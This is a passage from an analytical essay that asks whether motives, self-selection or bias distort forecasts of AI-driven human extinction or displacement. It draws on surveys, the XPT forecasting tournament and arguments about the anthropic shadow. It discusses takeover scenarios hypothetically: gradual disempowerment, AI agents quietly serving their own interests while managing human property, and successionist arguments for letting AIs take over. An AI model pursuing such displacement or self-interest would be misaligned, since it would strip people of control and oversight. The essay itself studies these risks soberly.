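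In an appendix, Kulveit says that successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then treat this as support for the much stronger claim that the forms likely to happen by default are good. The stronger claim needs a forecast of what those successors would be like. Kulveit's criticism does not depend on anyone's motives.

His diagnosis also does not affect the forecast of displacement. Kulveit and Sutton disagree about whether people should accept succession, but *Gradual Disempowerment* describes one way AI could displace humanity without anyone intending it.

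### Partiality as a motive for resistance

Successionists, in turn, accuse their opponents of bias. According to Vox, Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for opposing the idea that people should let digital minds take over. Speciesism means favouring a species merely because it is one's own, and the term implies a comparison with racism.

The economist Robin Hanson wrote *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* after a series of recorded conversations with people who disagree about AI. He argues that the factor that best explains their differences is how much they "other" AIs, meaning that they see humans as "us" and AIs as "them". In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he attributes this othering partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to fear of change, made worse by ignorance of what future AIs will be like.

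Hanson argues in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* that people should expect to disagree with their descendants even if nobody builds AI. Human cultures can vary enormously, and over the past 100,000 years they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy. He expects that pace to rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. Our descendants would then soon have values very different from ours, and some of them might live alongside us and be more powerful. Few people worry about this, yet Hanson thinks it closely resembles the scenario in which an AI rapidly improves itself and takes over. The differences are that the AI would be made of metal, would change faster, and, as a single dominant system, would be less likely to respect older minds' property.

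Hanson suggests that most people are vaguely optimistic about the future until someone shows it to them in plausible detail. Chatbots gave the public such a view of AI, and he compares the reaction to earlier opposition to nuclear energy and human genetic engineering. In *To Imagine AI, Imagine No AI*, he compares AIs to people who settle in space and come to differ greatly from those on Earth. Someone sufficiently partial to Earth's inhabitants could demand that nobody leave until Earth could control the settlers' minds. Hanson expects readers to find this demand absurd and to see restrictions on AI the same way.

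Hanson's Quillette article *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) calls future AIs "literally our descendants" and says that fighting them would be a huge evolutionary mistake, in a passage that *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) quotes and disputes. But AIs carry no human genes, so the instincts that genetic evolution gave people to protect their children provide no obvious reason to protect AIs. Even if AIs inherit human culture, people need not want whatever evolution rewards.

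The claim that fear of change drives concern about AI is easier to test. One reader told Hanson that he and many of his friends generally welcome new technologies but think superhuman AI could well end the human race. If many worried people are like this reader, a general fear of change explains little of the concern about AI. Researchers could survey people to see whether those who worry about AI also tend to oppose nuclear energy and genetic engineering.

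Hanson reports that most people who answered his questions worry much more about AIs with different values than about humans with different values. They assume that even very different humans would share more of what they care about, though they can't explain much about why. Hanson counts this against them, but people are often right about things they can't explain, and future humans would probably still have brains that produce familiar emotions, while AIs might not. *2012 Robin Hanson comment on intelligence explosion evidence* makes the related point that new generations do not normally exterminate the old. AIs might be more dangerous if they would differ from us far more than our descendants would. If Hanson denies that they would differ that much, the two sides disagree about a fact, and calling one side prejudiced does not settle the disagreement.

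Hanson does have factual reasons for his view. He expects many AIs from competing organisations, built to fit roughly human roles and tested by firms that would bear the losses if the AIs failed. He also thinks that humans obey the law mainly because they fear punishment and disapproval, so AIs would not need humanlike kindness to obey it. Someone could reject these reasons on the evidence without being prejudiced against AIs.

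Partiality could still affect forecasts. People tend to see outsiders as alike, so someone who thinks of AIs as "them" may assume too readily that all AIs would join forces against humans. Researchers could describe a rich, powerful and fast-changing population in 2150, and tell half the participants that its members are AIs and the other half that they are genetically enhanced humans. If participants rated the AIs as more likely to kill everyone else, that would show that the label affects forecasts. It would show prejudice only if the description included enough about the population's values and past behaviour to make the label irrelevant.

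### When partiality is not an error

People who prefer a human future need not be making a mistake. A father can save his own daughter from a fire before a stranger's child without believing that she is worth more. Vox's article applies the same idea to humanity, arguing that value is always value to someone and that "we're valuable to us".

In a conversation with Hanson on the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, the philosopher Agnes Callard distinguishes between judging that human civilisation is better than an AI one would be and simply preferring it. Hanson cites Herodotus's observation that everybody thinks their own culture is best, which is a reason to distrust such judgments. But someone could prefer human civilisation even after learning that it is less efficient and has many other faults. Herodotus's observation doesn't undermine that preference, because the preference doesn't depend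 on judging human civilisation to be better.

*Alignment and succession* defends such preferences with a thought experiment in which someone offers to replace a forest with plastic plants and drones that provide more of everything a visitor can name, such as greenness and birdsong. The visitor may still prefer the real forest without being able to list everything good about it. The essay concludes that "You're allowed to have goals just because you have them". One commenter replied that AI developers could use the same defence to justify building successors, and that AIs could use it to justify taking over the universe. The defence answers the charge that people's preferences are mistaken, but it cannot settle whose preferences should prevail.

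It is also unclear how far partiality extends. Another commenter felt no more attached to humans 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AIs, since both would have unfamiliar values. *Why I am not a successionist* distinguishes successors by descent. It contrasts humans, who replaced their chimp-like ancestors by descending from them, with a scenario in which chimps raise llamas for meat and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over. A chimp could object to this takeover without thinking llamas inferior.

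The same defence applies to successionists. If caring specially about humans is a value, so is not caring which species inherits the future, and Kulveit cannot show that a successionist has made an error by pointing to a motive alone. Either preference biases a forecast only when it changes the probability a person gives. For example, someone may exaggerate the chance of displacement because AIs seem sinister, or dismiss it because the idea is repugnant.

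### Displacement without a date

These motives have more room to influence forecasts when displacement is gradual, because it has no clear threshold.

In the scenario from *Gradual Disempowerment*, economies, cultures and states depend less on people as AI takes over their work. People then lose influence, and losses in one area speed up losses in others, for example when economic power is used to gain political influence. A comment on *Varieties of Doom* applies this reasoning to humanism, suggesting that it arose because ordinary people became economically and militarily valuable, and that full automation would reverse those incentives.

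Writers who disagree about the danger of AI find gradual displacement plausible. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) warns of an existential threat and expects any displacement to come through slow obsolescence rather than violence. Hanson thinks many fears of AI are overblown but finds it plausible that AIs' share of wealth will grow, perhaps because they are more patient or productive. Humans might then live comfortably but no longer be "at the center of running our civilization".

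Forecasters who expect the same course of events can still give different dates for human displacement if they define it differently. Suppose humans own all the world's wealth in 2030 and their share then halves every ten years. A forecaster who counts humanity as displaced once its share drops below half will date this to 2040, while one who sets the threshold at 10% will date it to about 2063. They would therefore disagree about whether humanity will be displaced by 2050.

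Wealth is also an imperfect measure of control. Hanson points out that when owners cannot easily see what their agents are doing, the agents can serve their own interests, and AIs that manage human property might do the same. If a government followed an AI's advice on every budget for 20 years, nobody would know whether it could still refuse until it tried.

How much control people have now is also uncertain. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes humanity as having largely been "in the driver's seat" throughout history, though people believed many of their goals came from God. Sutton counters that most people already have little influence over governments or nuclear weapons. Ordinary people may never have had much control to lose, if control means that they decide what happens. But if it only requires that some humans decide, humanity would still be in control under a dictator with an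 army of obedient AIs.

A forecast can depend on how the forecaster defines humanity, as with uploading, and values can influence that definition. Sutton says that people can choose whether to see AIs as their offspring or as something alien and horrifying. Someone who counts AIs as part of humanity may say that humanity still controls a world run entirely by AIs.

It is hard to say whether people's forecasts of gradual displacement are too low or too high. People may underestimate it because each year looks much like the last and no single scene comes to mind. Or they may overestimate it because almost any loss of human influence can look like the beginning of displacement. Forecasters can also avoid admitting a mistake more easily about gradual displacement than about extinction. If people are alive in 2046, someone who was certain of extinction by 2045 is plainly wrong, but someone who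 predicted gradual displacement by then can say that it is well under way.

Forecasters could instead ask something measurable, such as whether human wages will make up less than 10% of the world's income in 2060. This has a definite answer, but it is a different question. People could control AI-run companies and live on the income from them, or they could keep their jobs while AIs make the important decisions.

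## Reasons to suspect forecasts of doom

Some critics think forecasts usually overstate the risk of catastrophe. They argue that many people are ready to believe the world is ending whatever the evidence, that the people who study catastrophes are those who already expected them, and that every past prediction of the end has failed.

### Belief in the end of the world

*End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,409 Americans, about a third of whom believed that the world would end within their lifetime. The participants were Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. The researchers had first developed a 25-item questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people. It measures how near people feel the end is, whether they think humans will cause it,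 whether they think a divine force will cause it, how much influence they feel they have over it, and whether they expect it to be good or bad.

Each participant then answered questions about one randomly chosen kind of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. They rated how severe it was and how much of it they would tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme actions against it. According to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026), these actions included spending 10% of GDP on the problem, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government.

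The answers depended on what people believed about the end:

- **The end is near:** these people saw the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme action.
- **Humans will cause it:** these people also saw the risks as more severe and, according to UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, supported more extreme action.
- **A divine force will cause it:** these people were less willing to support extreme action.

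Expecting the end does not simply make people give up on the future. Petrova (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that people who thought the end would be good tolerated more risk but also supported more extreme action to prevent it, which puzzled the researchers.

The study did not ask for the probability of human extinction, and many participants probably had something else in mind. Billet told DW, in *American apocalypse* (2026), that some people mean extinction by "the end of the world", while others mean the collapse of civilisation or its transformation into a utopia. In the earlier study that Coleman and colleagues mention, only 3.1% of participants expected extinction within 100 years. Someone who believes that God will restore the Earth for the righteous may think extinction impossible, which would make their forecast of extinction too low.

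It is also unclear whether these beliefs distort people's judgments of risk. They accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, and the link remained when the researchers controlled for traits such as neuroticism and conspiratorial thinking. But someone who has good reason to fear nuclear war also has good reason to think the end may be near. Distortion would be more likely if people who expect the end because of nuclear war also rated unrelated risks, such as disinformation, as unusually severe.

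Some people who say the end is near may not believe it. Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) describes an Ipsos poll from May 2012 in which one in seven people worldwide said the end was near, and 8% expected it that December, when the Mayan calendar reset. Yet few people seem to have taken out large loans they expected never to repay. Answers like these could raise the mean in a survey about extinction but would affect the median much less, which is a reason to prefer Coleman and colleagues' median of 5% to their mean of 20%.

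Where religious belief makes people readier to expect extinction, it may do so by removing a bias. In two of the five studies in *It’s the end of the world and I feel fine* (2016), people who firmly believed in an immortal soul were less resistant than other people to an article predicting the end of humanity. If the others resisted because they found the prediction unbearable, the believers may have judged it more fairly. But in the other three studies, thoughts of symbolic immortality made believers more resistant to scientific evidence that humanity would end.

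### Who chooses to study catastrophe

People who expect catastrophe may be more likely to become specialists in catastrophic risk. This is a more relevant worry than religious belief, which probably explains little about the specialists' forecasts.

Self-selection can raise specialists' average forecast even if none of them has a motive to exaggerate. Suppose 90 students read the same arguments about AI, and the evidence supports a 3% risk of extinction. They weigh it imperfectly, so 30 settle on 1%, 30 on 3% and 30 on 5%. If only the most worried 30 become specialists, a survey of specialists will give an average of 5%, whereas surveying all 90 would give the correct 3%.

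In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) suspects that many specialists are pessimistic in general. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) were more pessimistic than superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts. Respondents also estimated the chance that, before 2100, a natural disaster such as an asteroid strike or a supervolcanic eruption would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. The third who were most worried about AI gave 0.14%, and the third who were least worried gave 0.01%.

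Fear of AI should not make an asteroid strike seem more likely. If anything, people who think AI may kill everyone by 2060 should consider extinction by asteroid slightly less likely, because there might be nobody left for an asteroid to kill in 2080. Clancy concludes that either the specialists are too pessimistic or the superforecasters are too optimistic, and thinks the first is more likely. Pessimists have a reason to study catastrophic risk, but optimists have no special reason to enter forecasting tournaments or do well in them. Superforecasters also find out when they have been too optimistic, while specialists may never get such feedback.

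That feedback comes from questions about the near future, though, so it may not correct optimism about rare disasters over a century. The gap between 0.14% and 0.01% also does not show which group is wrong. If the supereruption of about 75,000 years ago did leave only a few thousand people alive, one such disaster in 75,000 years suggests a chance of about 0.1% between 2022 and 2100, which is closer to the more worried group's answer. A single event with an uncertain death toll is weak evidence, but it gives some reason to doubt that the worried group was the biased one.

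The gap between forecasts may come from how people express small probabilities rather than from pessimism. Some people write 0.1% for anything they consider very unlikely, while others write 0.01%. Asking the same people about unlikely good events would help distinguish the two explanations, because people who avoid tiny numbers should give those events higher probabilities than pessimists do.

It is also unclear how much a tendency of this size would affect forecasts about AI, because the answers about asteroids fit two possibilities. The tendency might multiply every small probability by 14, which could turn a forecast of 0.5% into one of 7%. Or it might add 0.13 percentage points to every forecast, which would hardly matter.

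### An audience at Harvard

A survey at a public event at Harvard in March 2026 shows how unusual a self-selected group can be. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke about the danger of superhuman AI. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then led a conversation that included counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) matched the answers that 89 of about 180 attendees gave before and after the event. Even before the talk, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was between 40% and 60%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%.

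Self-selection probably explains much of the difference. Audience members who had heard little about the arguments gave estimates about as high as those who knew them well, so detailed knowledge does not explain the audience's worry. The audience also answered a slightly different question. They had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and they chose from seven ranges, only one of which was below 5%. The middle range was labelled "roughly a coin flip", which may have attracted people with no idea, just as some people answer 50% when asked about their own survival. AI had also advanced a great deal since 2023.

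After the event, the median moved to between 60% and 80%, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had known little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, but ten people are too few to show a pattern. The newcomers may have heard good arguments for the first time, or felt pressure to agree with the speaker, though the survey was anonymous. Either way, a survey taken only after the talk could not have separated the effect of the talk from the effect of who came to hear it.

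### The argument from failed prophecy

People have predicted the end of the world many times, and it has not ended. Critics often cite this record against warnings about AI. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* compares Yudkowsky with Paul Ehrlich, who predicted disaster from overpopulation, and asks by what date Yudkowsky would admit he was wrong. That is a reasonable question for anyone who is sure of doom. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* discusses an argument by Ryan Briggs, who adds that warnings about AI closely resemble secular versions of messianic prophecies.

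Failed predictions of doom are stronger evidence against a new prediction when they are similar to it. If historians found 100 dated predictions of the end of the world, all of them wrong, Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from past cases, would give the next such prediction a 1 in 102 chance of being right, or about 1%. But this treats a prediction based on scripture and one based on the study of engineered viruses as cases of the same kind.

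Lists of failed predictions also tend to include warnings that were not about extinction. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander discusses the argument that AI will be safe because people once feared coffee, which turned out to be safe. He points out that warnings about overpopulation and global cooling did not claim that everyone would die. People who compile these lists may also leave out warnings that came true. In *The doomers were right*, algon33 challenges the assumption that people who warned about new technologies have always been wrong.

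Failed predictions of doom show that people can be certain that the end is coming and be wrong. They are evidence that the people who named a date were overconfident, and a reason to distrust anyone who reaches a similar conclusion in a similar way. They count much less against someone who gives a 5% chance of extinction by 2100, because that person also expects humanity to survive.

*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* gives another reply, which is that if a prediction of extinction had come true, nobody would be here to record it. Anyone who looks back at past predictions of extinction will therefore find that they all failed, even if the forecasters were skilled.

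### The anthropic shadow

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that survivors will underestimate the risk of natural disasters if they rely on how often disasters have happened. Nobody can observe a past disaster that would have left no observers, so the past looks safe to survivors. They call these unobservable events the anthropic shadow. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, similarly object to inferring that cosmic catastrophes must be rare because life on Earth has lasted so long.

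In one example, each long period has a 50% chance of a supereruption, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 100 worlds, 50 have no eruption in a given period. The other 50 have one, and people survive in only five of them. So among the 55 worlds with survivors, only one in 11 had an eruption, and the true rate is 5.5 times the rate the survivors see.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but argues that it does not show that survivors should raise their estimates. They also have to take into account that they survived, which would be very unlikely if eruptions were common. For example, suppose people have survived 11 periods and find traces of exactly one eruption. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 50% or one in 11:

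1. The probability of surviving all 11 periods is about 0.14% at the higher rate and 39% at the lower one. Survival therefore favours the lower rate by about 280 to 1.
2. Among survivors, finding exactly one eruption has a probability of about 39% at the higher rate and 10% at the lower one. This favours the higher rate by about 4 to 1, and it is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues emphasise.
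3. Together, the evidence favours the lower rate by about 72 to 1. The ratio would be exactly the same if eruptions were harmless.

So the survivors can estimate the rate of eruptions from the ones they find, just as someone can estimate a coin's bias by counting heads. The estimate will be uncertain if there are few periods to count, but the shadow does not make it too low.

Thomas argues that survivors should judge how often eruptions happen by the evidence they have, even if they could not have had any other. A defender of the anthropic shadow might object that survivors could never have found a fatal eruption in their past, while someone who tosses a coin can see either side. Thomas replies with the example of Jill, who studies the Earth from Mars and could have discovered a fatal eruption there, since it would not have prevented her from existing. If Jill finds that one eruption occurred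 in 11 periods and that humans are still alive, she should conclude that eruptions are fairly rare. Jack, who lives on Earth and knows the same history, should conclude the same.

This also counts against Bostrom's earlier argument that humanity's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Some unusual assumptions might still support the anthropic shadow. In a forum discussion that Rose (2024) started about the paper, one commenter described a rule that would support it. People would reason as if they had been randomly assigned a date first, and then a world in which someone was alive at that date. Survival until then would not be evidence for a safe world over a dangerous one. The commenter did not think anyone endorses this rule.

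If Thomas is right, the argument from failed prophecy regains some of its force. Suppose 20 past predictions of extinction had each had an independent 10% chance of coming true. Humanity would then have had only about a 12% chance of outlasting them all. Its survival is therefore some evidence that the predictions were less likely to come true than that.

Humanity has survived for about 200,000 years, which is strong evidence that the risk of extinction from natural causes is low. If that risk were 0.7% per century, the chance of surviving this long would have been about one in a million. But survival is much weaker evidence about the risk from new technologies. Nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years, and even if they had a 1% chance of wiping out humanity each year, we would have had about a 45% chance of surviving until now. Advanced AI has an even shorter record, so forecasters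 have to judge its risk mostly on other evidence.

### The dispute of September 2026

Critics and supporters of extinction warnings accused each other of bad motives in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a researcher still at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%.

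Coxon said the warnings were not a marketing stunt, and that executives toned down their fears in public to sound sensible. Opponents attacked Coxon's character. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies, wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that they misreported how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Marcus rejected these attacks but said that "Doomers" are very good at winning publicity and funding, and that their warnings have brought AI companies more investment. The science writer Philip Ball went further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, accusing the industry of cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are dangerous because they are so powerful.

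Coxon's and Hubinger's statements are evidence that the fear is sincere, and Marcus accepts that at least some companies really hold it. That weakens the charge that the warnings are marketing, but people can sincerely believe things that are false. Ball thinks the companies now seem to believe their own myth, so proof of their sincerity would not count against his explanation. Marcus's point about investment concerns the effects of the warnings, which could be correct even if they make companies richer.

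Coxon's resignation removed one possible motive, the wish to protect his job, but may have created another, the wish to justify leaving. Researchers could tell whether working at the companies had changed his forecast only if they knew what he had predicted before he joined.

Both sides also gave arguments about the risk itself. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one. Marcus doubts that AI will try to take over any time soon. He also argues that even a superintelligent AI that wanted to take over would need a way to kill every human, and says he has never seen a sophisticated account of how it could. He thinks people who understand the technology may know little about war. Unlike Coxon's politics, a detailed account of such a war or evidence of progress on alignment could change a forecast.

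Marcus's objection applies more to extinction than to displacement. An AI that took control and left some people alive would not need to solve the problem he describes, so someone could accept his argument and still expect humanity to lose control. Different dates also explain part of the disagreement. Marcus denies that AI will kill everyone by 2030, while Hubinger's estimate covers the period to 2036. Someone who saw a 2% chance of extinction by 2030 and a 12% chance by 2036 could agree with Hubinger and still say that humanity will very probably be here in 2030.

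## What resolved forecasts show about bias

Researchers can score forecasters on questions that now have answers instead of examining their motives. If people who expect extinction are consistently too pessimistic about other things, or people who dismiss it consistently fail to see change coming, their records should show it. The XPT, the 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and experts forecast threats to humanity, is the largest source of such records.

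### The tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants and had four stages. Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts. Later the organisers merged the groups so that the two sides could debate, and participants submitted new forecasts.

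The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasts for 2100 could not be checked in time to reward accuracy, so the organisers also tried rewarding participants who correctly predicted what the others would say. The table shows the median forecasts for 2100 from Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, comments on it, and *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

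| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war, although in percentage points the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. An explanation that concerns only AI, such as superforecasters' unfamiliarity with AI safety research, therefore cannot account for the whole disagreement, but a general difference in pessimism, or in how people express small probabilities, might.

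The 6% is also a poor measure of what experts in general believe. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on extinction risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out at a higher rate, 51% compared with 19%, and one commenter on the announcement suspects that those who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

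### Four months of debate

The debate barely changed either side's views. Karger and colleagues argue that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners would, but less puzzling if they looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These people also overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

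However, forecasters could make ordinary short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones because they sincerely believe them, rather than because they won't be embarrassed if the long-range ones are wrong. Someone who thinks that AI will become dangerous in the 2040s has no reason to expect anything unusual in 2024.

The format may also have made persuasion difficult. One participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then they had forgotten the question. They also recalled that their team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another participant would have preferred calls to comment threads.

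Participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower probabilities of extinction. This is weak evidence that low probabilities are right, because people may assume that others think roughly as they do. If so, those with unusual views will predict others badly even if their views are correct.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four things that happened.

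| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so one such event happening does not necessarily mean the forecast was mistaken. Four unlikely events all happening is stronger evidence of error. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' a chance of about 1 in 500. But the outcomes were not independent, because rapid progress in language models would make all four more likely. If they were as closely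 connected as possible, the chance of all four would equal the smallest figure in each column, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The four errors are therefore closer to one large error than to four separate ones.

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

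Across all questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of the educated public did much worse, scoring about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule also predicts that humanity will not go extinct, and that prediction would be correct every year until extinction happened. We can therefore infer very little about extinction from the rule's success on the 38 questions.

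The median of participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, because some errors cancelled out. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but no such evidence that they beat the trend. Taking the median did not correct the error about AI, because most participants shared it.

### Whether one bias explains both errors

Forecasters underestimated AI but overestimated climate technology. Neither a reluctance to expect change nor too much faith in technology would explain both errors, because each bias would have skewed both forecasts in the same direction.

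Desirability bias could explain both, but comparing the experts with the superforecasters doesn't support that explanation. Most people would like clean energy to be cheap, and someone who fears AI might hope that it advances slowly. If such hopes had shaped the forecasts, the people most afraid of AI should have expected the slowest progress. The experts thought AI was more likely to cause extinction than the superforecasters did, yet they gave higher probabilities to all four AI outcomes. This comparison is not decisive, since people may fear AI because they expect rapid progress.

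Alternatively, participants may have expected every technology to advance at a similar, moderate pace. This resembles the flattening in people's beliefs about their own survival, in which they give similar answers for likely and unlikely events. Expecting a similar pace for every technology would explain both errors, but it is not necessarily a bias. Someone who cannot tell in advance which technologies will advance quickly should make a middling forecast for all of them. The fast ones will then exceed the forecast, and the slow ones will fall short of it.

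Experts expected more change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made the experts more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Superforecasters may give low forecasts of extinction because they generally expect little change, but these results do not show whether that habit makes their extinction forecasts more or less accurate.

### AI forecasts since the tournament

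Repeated errors in the same direction are better evidence of bias than a single error, and forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. For example, in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet formally validated the result. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that summer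 of AI solving one in 2026.

Todd's own forecasts were also too low, for reasons that look cognitive rather than motivated. AI progress sped up in 2024, but Todd often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also did not appreciate that a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and then made more accurate forecasts.

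Superforecasters have changed their minds too. In the nine months before a survey in April and May 2026, they raised their expectations of AI's effect on society about twice as much as experts did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If AGI arrives before 2100, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. But superforecasters probably remained too cautious about the near future. Their median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.5 hours, with 80% reliability. A model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

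These repeated errors are not fully independent, because one acceleration in AI progress could cause many of them. They are also more about AI's abilities than its effects on the world. Most forecasters did not expect AI to have large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. A forecast of extinction depends on both AI's abilities and their effects.

### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

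Superforecasters' records may not be a good reason to prefer their 1% to the experts' 6%. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, argues that superforecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. The competition in which researchers first identified them covered events between a few weeks and several months away, according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021).

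The Forecasting Research Institute used the 38 resolved questions to test whether more accurate participants gave higher or lower forecasts of long-term risks. The correlations between short-run accuracy and forecasts of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So the participants' records so far give little reason to trust the high forecasts of extinction more than the low ones, or the reverse.

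A real link between forecasting skill and forecasts of extinction could have gone undetected, so these results don't show that the truth lies halfway between 1% and 6%, or that forecasting skill is useless for judging extinction. Scores on 38 questions, several of them about the same advance in AI, are a noisy measure of skill, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. Suppose the true correlation between skill and forecasts of extinction is −0.3, and luck accounts for three quarters of the variation in scores. The expected correlation between scores and forecasts would then be only −0.15, about the smallest that would be statistically significant with 169 people. The participants were also much more alike in accuracy than people in general, which makes any link harder to detect.

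Some evidence suggests that experts can forecast decades ahead with some accuracy. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a study in which experts forecast slow changes in world politics. On at least some types of question, their 25-year forecasts were more accurate than a simple extrapolation from past rates, though much less accurate than their forecasts for two years or less. The result may not carry over to human extinction, which is not a slow change of this kind.

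### Scoring forecasts of rare events

A proper scoring rule grades forecasts so that people get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. The two best-known rules for yes-or-no questions are:

- **Brier score:** the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. It measures inaccuracy, as AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* points out, so lower is better.
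- **Logarithmic score:** the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better.

For example, someone who says that rain is 70% likely gets a Brier score of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it does not. Their logarithmic scores are −0.36 and −1.20, respectively. If they believe 70%, they expect an average Brier score of 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% would worsen this to 0.25, so they expect to score better by reporting the probability they believe.

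Scores take a long time to separate forecasters who disagree about rare events. Suppose that a certain kind of disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening in each of many independent cases. Priya says 0.1% every time and Lukas says 1%. Under the logarithmic score:

1. When no disaster happens, Priya's score is better by ln(0.999 ÷ 0.99), or about 0.00905.
2. When one happens, her score is worse by ln(0.01 ÷ 0.001), or about 2.303. This wipes out her gains from about 254 cases without a disaster.
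3. On average she gains 0.999 × 0.00905 − 0.001 × 2.303, or about 0.00674 per case.
4. The results favour her forecasts over his by 20 to 1 once her total lead reaches ln 20, or about 2.996. At 0.00674 per case, this takes about 445 cases on average.

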